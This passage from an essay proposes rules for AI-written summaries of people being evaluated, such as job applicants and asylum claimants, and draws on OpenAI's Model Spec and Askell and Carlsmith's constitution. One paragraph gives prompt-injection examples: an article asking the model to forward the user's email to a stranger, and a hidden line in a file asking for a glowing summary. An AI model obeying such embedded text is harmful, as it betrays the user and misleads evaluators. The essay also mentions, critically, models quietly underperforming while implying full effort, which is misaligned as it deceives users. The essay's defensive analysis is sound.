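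OpenAI gives fairness firmer protection than Askell and Carlsmith do. The company ranks its rules by authority and puts its fairness rule at the highest level, which no user or developer can override. Models must ignore irrelevant details and apply the same standards to similar cases. In OpenAI's example, a model breaks the rule if a user asks it to score identical proofs by Mike and Maria and it gives Mike 5 and Maria 4.5. Askell and Carlsmith include equal and fair treatment in an unranked list of values that Claude has to weigh against one another.

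The two-proofs example is easier than the evaluator's problem because both requests come in one conversation, where the model can see the score it gave Mike. An assistant that summarises each application separately has no other summary to compare. The example also uses a numerical score, so it doesn't settle whether writing "the ability to direct staff" in one summary and "staff management" in another counts as different treatment.

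Privacy rules give subjects little protection once an evaluator has the file. OpenAI tells its models not to disclose private information about people, but makes an exception for summarising or otherwise transforming text the user supplies, because users gain little they didn't already have. In its example, a model may turn an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers. By that reasoning, an assistant could mention that the hospital manager spent eight months caring for a parent. The fairness rule gives a better reason to leave this out, since it is irrelevant to the job.

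OpenAI has revised the Model Spec twice since the October 2025 edition quoted here. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 revision mainly added principles for teenage users. Among other changes, the August 2026 revision clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Neither description mentions changes to the guidance on omission, fairness or privacy, though both revisions included unspecified small edits.

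These documents record what the companies want from their models. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude's behaviour might not always match their intentions, so an employer can't treat either document as evidence that a particular summary is fair.

### Eight rules for digests of people

Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, because rules fail in situations that nobody foresaw. They make an exception where errors are so serious that people need to predict and check what a model does. Summaries used to evaluate people fit that exception well, because an outsider can't easily tell whether an assistant used good judgment about an absent applicant but can see whether a claim has a page reference.

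The table lists eight proposed rules, each with the evidence that comes closest to testing it. The studies of hiring, peer review and casework did not test the rules as a set.

| Rule | Closest existing test |
|---|---|
| Apply the evaluator's criteria alike to every subject | Résumé digests in a fixed format, without a free format for comparison |
| Report facts before any evaluation and keep the two apart | LLM judges who read an evaluative sentence with and without the facts |
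| Point to the passage behind each claim | Caseworkers' comments on a tool without references |
| Keep the material facts on both sides | Prompts for full coverage, with mixed results on older models |
| Say what is missing or unreadable | None on evaluators |
| Infer no traits and leave out irrelevant personal matters | A simulation in which digests hid the applicant's name |
| Give a verdict only when asked, with reasons | Experiments on recommendations, none on digests with and without a verdict |
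| Point to the file when a case is close | Repeat runs that find unstable digests, without evaluators |

**Every digest should use the same criteria.** The evaluator should supply the criteria before the assistant sees the first file. Each digest should print them as headings in the same order, with "nothing in the file" under any that would otherwise be empty. Otherwise, the assistant can report one applicant's leadership and another's punctuality, leaving the evaluator to compare different things. MetaWriter's uneven highlighting had a similar effect on one user.

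Asking the model to be neutral is not enough on its own, since doing so left most of the bias in place in the PNAS study of hiring. Fixed headings should help by leaving the model fewer choices, although the wording of Nghiem's four-sentence digests still changed with the name. When the criteria are fixed, any mistake in them affects everybody. The recruiting team whose rubric had an irrelevant seventh item might have noticed it sooner if it had appeared at the top of every candidate's page.

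**Keep facts and evaluation apart.** In Nghiem's simulation, scores varied much more when the judge read only the evaluative sentence than when it read the whole digest. This supports showing the facts whenever an evaluation appears. Asch's findings support putting the facts first, because his students interpreted later traits in light of earlier ones. Zyskind's template for research questions worked well with the judgment at the beginning, but it solved a different problem, which was that models' judgments were buried. A labelled space for the judgment at the end might have worked too.

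**The digest should cite the passage behind each sentence.** A reference lets an evaluator check a sentence in seconds, and some Home Office caseworkers blamed the lack of references for their small time savings. The assistant can also check its own draft against the cited passages, which is how Zyskind's models caught most of their own wrong claims. The digest should quote the file where the choice of word could decide the case, as with "warrant" or "supervision". However, references can't reveal an omission, and a page number beside every sentence may make a selective digest look more thorough than it is.

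**Keep the material facts on both sides.** A fact is material if leaving it out would noticeably change the evaluator's judgment. The averaging rule makes this more exact. With n facts of equal weight and an average judgment of J, leaving out a fact of value v changes the judgment by:

Change = (J − v) / (n − 1)

For the hospital manager, J is 0.5 and n is 4.

| Fact left out | Value | Judgment without it | Change |
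|---|---|---|---|
| Records migration | +3 | −0.33 | −0.83 |
| Strong reference | +2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Cancelled project | −2 | 1.33 | +0.83 |
| Supervision remark | −1 | 1.0 | +0.5 |

The facts furthest from the average matter most, so an assistant should be slowest to drop them. Models that treat frequency as importance drop them first. In the invented reviews of the exam-question paper, leaving out the single objection raises the judgment by 1, while leaving out one of the approvals lowers it by only 0.33.

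A fact can be material even if it doesn't change the final decision. The manager is already below the cut-off of 1, so if only decision-changing facts counted, the assistant could drop both the migration and the strong reference. The evaluator may also have a different cut-off in mind, or none.

**The assistant should say what is missing or unreadable.** Readers fill gaps with guesses and stay confident, as Asch's checklist and the consumer studies showed. In two examples from OpenAI that carry over easily, glare hides part of a document and a photograph of a pill bottle is blurred. The model should say that it can't read the text and ask for help, without guessing the name of the pill. In a digest, "page 3 of the second reference is illegible" is far more useful than a general warning that the summary may be incomplete.

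The summary can report text in the file that tries to instruct the assistant. OpenAI gives such text no authority. In one example, a user pastes in an article on productivity that ends with a request to search the user's email and forward any matches to a stranger. The model summarises the article and mentions the request, but doesn't act on it. The assistant should treat an applicant's hidden sentence asking for a glowing summary the same way, but should quote it without accusing the applicant, who may have used someone else's template.

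**An assistant should not infer traits or include irrelevant personal matters.** If a source says that someone "needed close supervision in the first year", the summary should not say that the person "lacks independence". Gilovich found that people who retell a story tend to turn descriptions of behaviour into claims about character, so an assistant should report the circumstances along with the behaviour. The rule also covers small assumptions, such as a person's gender. OpenAI marks it as an error when a user asks what to say to "my nurse" and the model refers to the nurse as "her".

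Which details are irrelevant depends on the decision. A council assessing an older woman needs to know that she can't wash without help, and an asylum claim may consist almost entirely of personal matters. Caring for family is irrelevant to an application for a hospital IT job. The evidence for leaving such details out is indirect. In Nghiem's simulation, group differences almost disappeared when the digest hid the name.

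**Give a verdict only when asked.** The contrast between Wilson's participants, who saw recommendations, and PSG's recruiters, who saw none, only weakly supports this rule. Leaving out the verdict is still the precaution with the least downside, because an evaluator who wants one can ask for it. If the evaluator asks, the assistant should answer plainly. Askell and Carlsmith call a deliberately vague answer "epistemic cowardice" and count it as a breach of honesty. The answer should refer to the criteria, give the main reasons and name the fact that would change the verdict.

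**The assistant should point to the file when a case is close.** Evaluators would soon ignore a reminder that appeared on every digest. Askell and Carlsmith make a related point about training, where a rule such as always recommending professional help could teach a model to care more about covering itself than about the person it is helping. A case is close if reading one fact a little differently would change the outcome, and the digest should name that fact and its page. It should not call the candidate borderline, because that would be a verdict. The repeat-run check could also identify digests that need a second look, though recruiters who rarely open transcripts may ignore a pointer too.

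### Where the rules conflict

A digest has to leave something out. Suppose a recruiter allows room for only three of the manager's four relevant facts. Any choice of three moves the judgment away from the full file's 0.5. Two facts can keep it at 0.5, since the migration and the cancelled project have that average, and so do the strong reference and the supervision remark.

An assistant should not search for a short selection of facts that reproduces the judgment of the whole file. To find one, it must first decide how good the applicant is, and the evaluator would then receive that verdict as two seemingly neutral facts. An evaluator who cared more about references than projects also couldn't recover what was missing. It is better to keep all four facts and shorten each, since "led a hospital's migration to a new records system" takes only nine words. If the limit still forces out a material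 fact, the digest should name the subject of that fact and give its page.

An assistant that cuts words can easily lose short qualifiers such as "in the first year", so it should drop a whole minor fact before it removes the qualifier from a major one.

The rule about both sides can produce false balance if an assistant treats it as a quota. Suppose an applicant has three good facts worth +3, +3 and +2, and one small complaint about a late form worth −0.5, for an average of about 1.9. If the assistant gives the complaint as much space as all the good facts together, and the reader gives it three times its proper weight, the average falls to about 1.1. Some files have only one side. OpenAI warns its models against false neutrality, using the example of whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, where the model should simply answer yes.

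OpenAI's standard for controversial topics is to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. In summaries about people, evidence is a better guide than acceptance, as with the lone objection to the exam-question paper.

The evaluator's wishes and the subject's interests conflict less often than one might expect. A recruiter who asks for a summary usually wants to hire well, and an accurate summary helps with that. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to consider such final goals as well as the literal request. The subject is entitled to an accurate summary, but not to a favourable one. The hospital manager would presumably like the assistant to leave out the cancelled project, but the other applicants are also being judged in their absence, and the omission would put them at a disadvantage.

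A model trained to be tactful may soften a reference out of kindness to the applicant. Askell and Carlsmith discuss someone whose pet died of a preventable illness and who asks whether they could have acted differently. Claude may choose what to emphasise and frame it with compassion, as long as it doesn't deceive. There, the person reading Claude's answer is the one who needs comfort, but a softened reference is read by a recruiter, who bases a decision on it.

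The evaluator's and the subject's interests do diverge when the evaluator wants something the subject has good reason to keep out. If a recruiter asks whether anything in the file suggests an applicant plans to have children, OpenAI's fairness rule gives the assistant grounds to decline that part and summarise the rest. The assistant should say it has left the question unanswered. Askell and Carlsmith object to a model that quietly does a worse job while implying it has done its best.

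A question about the eight-month gap is harder. The recruiter may be asking for an innocent reason, such as checking that the dates on the form are complete. Refusing to answer would probably hurt the manager, because the recruiter can see the gap in the file and may imagine dismissal or prison. If asked, the assistant should give the dates and the reason together.

Too much caution would make these digests worse. Askell and Carlsmith list needless disclaimers, moralising and unfounded suspicion of the user among the failures they want Claude to avoid. A recruiter with 80 applications doesn't need a paragraph about bias for each one. The assistant can follow most of the rules through the layout of the digest, without lecturing. When it does need to raise a concern, such as a criterion that seems unrelated to the job, one sentence is enough, and the evaluator then decides.

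The assistant also shouldn't secretly take the side of the person being evaluated. OpenAI forbids its models to act as enforcers of law or morality, and it says that a model helping someone with a difficult colleague must never message the colleague on its own initiative. An assistant that suspects an unfair rejection can tell the evaluator but shouldn't write to the applicant.

The assistant should interrupt more readily when the stakes are higher. Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude to consider how severe and reversible a harm is and how vulnerable the people affected are. If a date in an asylum interview is unclear, the assistant may be justified in asking the caseworker to check the transcript before it finishes the digest, but in an application for a summer job it can mention the date in the line about unreadable pages.

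### Requests for one side only

A lawyer preparing an asylum appeal may ask an assistant for the strongest case the transcript supports. Both companies allow this. OpenAI says its models should generally argue any side of a question when asked. Askell and Carlsmith treat a persuasive essay as a performative assertion, a statement that both parties know is not the speaker's own view. The lawyer isn't misled, and the tribunal expects an advocate to argue for one side.

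A caseworker who finds the lawyer's digest in the file a month later may mistake it for a neutral summary. A heading such as "Prepared for the claimant's representative: points in support" prevents most of this confusion. The assistant should also give the lawyer the unfavourable facts separately. If the claimant remembers leaving in March but a travel document is dated April, the lawyer needs to know about the discrepancy to prepare an answer.

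An evaluator might similarly ask for "the grounds for rejecting this applicant." The manager's file contains two, worth −2 and −1, which average −1.5. A digest of the manager's merits would average 2.5. The two digests would thus lead to judgments four points apart, and an evaluator who asks only for the grounds for rejection may never see the merits. An opponent or a judge can challenge an advocate's one-sided digest, but when a recruiter reads one alone, nobody is there to answer it.

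The published rules don't settle this case. The constitution's rule against deception protects the user, and this user asked for a slanted text. Askell and Carlsmith say that their honesty principles cover only Claude's own assertions, so whether Claude should help with someone else's one-sided project depends on the likely harm. A user's explicit instruction can override OpenAI's defaults in favour of objectivity and against omission.

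The assistant doesn't have to refuse, because recruiters can have honest reasons to look for weaknesses, such as testing a favourite candidate before making an offer. It can list the grounds, label the list as one-sided and add the material facts on the other side in one line: "Against this, the applicant led a hospital's records migration and has a strong reference." A reader who gives all four facts their proper weight returns to 0.5. An evaluator who wants such a list should request one for every applicant still in the running, because looking for faults in one file and merits in another breaks the rule on equal criteria.

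If the evaluator has already rejected the applicant and needs to explain why, the assistant should ask for the actual reasons and write those. If it searched the file for better ones, the letter would mislead the applicant, and OpenAI's default rule against lying covers third parties as well as users. If the evaluator reveals that the real reason is the applicant's pregnancy and wants a more acceptable reason to give, the assistant should refuse outright, because OpenAI's fairness rule applies whatever the user instructs.

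A software vendor may also request a one-sided summary by telling the assistant, in instructions that recruiters can't see, to explain why each applicant fits the job. Nghiem's prompt asked for much the same thing, and the resulting digests raised applicants' scores. OpenAI gives developers broad latitude to change a model's point of view and acknowledges that users may not know. Askell and Carlsmith let businesses restrict what Claude discusses or reveals, but not use it to deceive users in ways that harm them. An instruction to report only strengths falls somewhere between restriction and harmful deception. The digest should therefore state its purpose at the top, for example "This summary gives reasons in the applicant's favour", so that the recruiter at least knows it is one-sided.

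### Whose responsibility it is

One objection to any rules for an assistant's summaries is that they place the duty on the wrong party. The evaluator makes the decision, and the institution chooses the software, sets the workload and answers to the courts. An assistant can't be sued or dismissed. On this view, the rules may also do harm by giving a hurried employer an excuse to say that the software takes care of fairness, and they let a few AI companies shape how thousands of employers judge people.

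The objection is right about who should answer for the decision, but an evaluator can take responsibility only for what they have a chance to notice. A caseworker who reads only the digest of the invented asylum interview can't tell that it leaves out a warrant. The full transcript would show the omission, but an institution that buys a summarising tool to save time gives its staff a reason to rely on the digest.

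Askell and Carlsmith's account of harm helps to divide the responsibility. They hold Claude to a higher standard for what it does unprompted than for what someone asks it to do. They also consider direct harm worse than harm that happens through another person's free choice, as when a locksmith teaches a class to someone who later breaks into a house. The evaluator chooses whether to reject someone, which reduces the assistant's share of the responsibility. But no one asked for the slant in an ordinary digest, and the evaluator's choice is less free than it looks if the digest omits the fact that would have changed it. In practice, the duty falls on the developer that trains the model and the vendor that writes its instructions.

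The worry about a few companies' influence is partly a reason to have the rules. If one model summarises applications for thousands of employers, the way it summarises them already affects those employers' judgments, with or without published principles. Askell and Carlsmith make the same point about Claude's effect on opinion, since a nudge that would matter little from one person matters more from a system that talks to very many people. The developer has less influence on the judgment when the evaluator sets the criteria and the summary gives page numbers for its facts.

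Whatever rules the assistant follows, the institution itself still has to meet its legal duties, tell the people being evaluated that a summary exists, give staff enough time to read, and compare a sample of summaries with the files. If an employer does none of this, a better assistant will make the summaries fairer, but the employer may still make unfair decisions.

### The hospital manager's digest, rewritten

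The invented file doesn't give the wording of the strong reference, so the digest below supplies a sentence for it and page numbers. The recruiter has asked for a summary and given two criteria.

> This digest uses the same criteria for every applicant, which are their record on large IT projects and their referees' accounts of their work. It lists projects in date order and references in file order. The applicant led a hospital's migration to a new records system (p. 1), then ran a second project, which the employer cancelled after an overrun (p. 2). The file does not give the cause of the overrun, which still needs to be checked and which the applicant may be able to explain. Referee A writes, "I would hire this person again tomorrow" (p. 4). Referee B writes that the applicant "needed close supervision in the first year" (p. 5) and does not describe later years. Every digest for this post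 leaves out personal and family matters. All pages were readable.

The dates and the file determine the order, so the assistant doesn't choose which fact makes the first impression. Date order is fair across many files, but it helps this applicant, whose successful project came first, and can hurt another whose failure came first. An evaluator who worries about this could have the software alternate the order.

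The clause "which the employer cancelled after an overrun" reports what happened without assigning blame. "Failed to deliver a second project" would present the applicant as the cause, and "gained experience on a challenging second project" would hide the result. The sentence after the original clause states the limit of what the file shows. Without it, many readers would guess the cause.

The summary quotes both referees. If it had quoted only Referee B and paraphrased Referee A as "positive", the criticism would have been more vivid than the praise. It also keeps "in the first year" in Referee B's remark, and the note about later years discourages readers from assuming either that the problem went away or that it continued.

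The digest doesn't mention the eight-month gap or the parent. It also leaves out employment dates, because they would show the gap without the harmless reason for it. Every digest for the post includes the same line about personal matters, so the line reveals nothing about this applicant. If it appeared only when the assistant had removed something, it would encourage the recruiter to look for what was missing.

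The digest includes no score and no "strong candidate overall". If a recruiter gives each of the four facts its original value and weights them equally, the score is 0.5, the same as for the full file. A recruiter who gives bad news extra weight will reach a lower score from either text, and the digest can't prevent that. An employer could test whether real recruiters reach the same judgment from both by giving the digest to half of them and the file to the other half.

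If the recruiter then asks whether to interview, the assistant might answer: "The file is mixed. One large project succeeded and one was cancelled, and the references differ. The cause of the overrun matters most, and a short call could settle it." The assistant has now stated which fact it considers decisive, and the recruiter can read page 2 and disagree.
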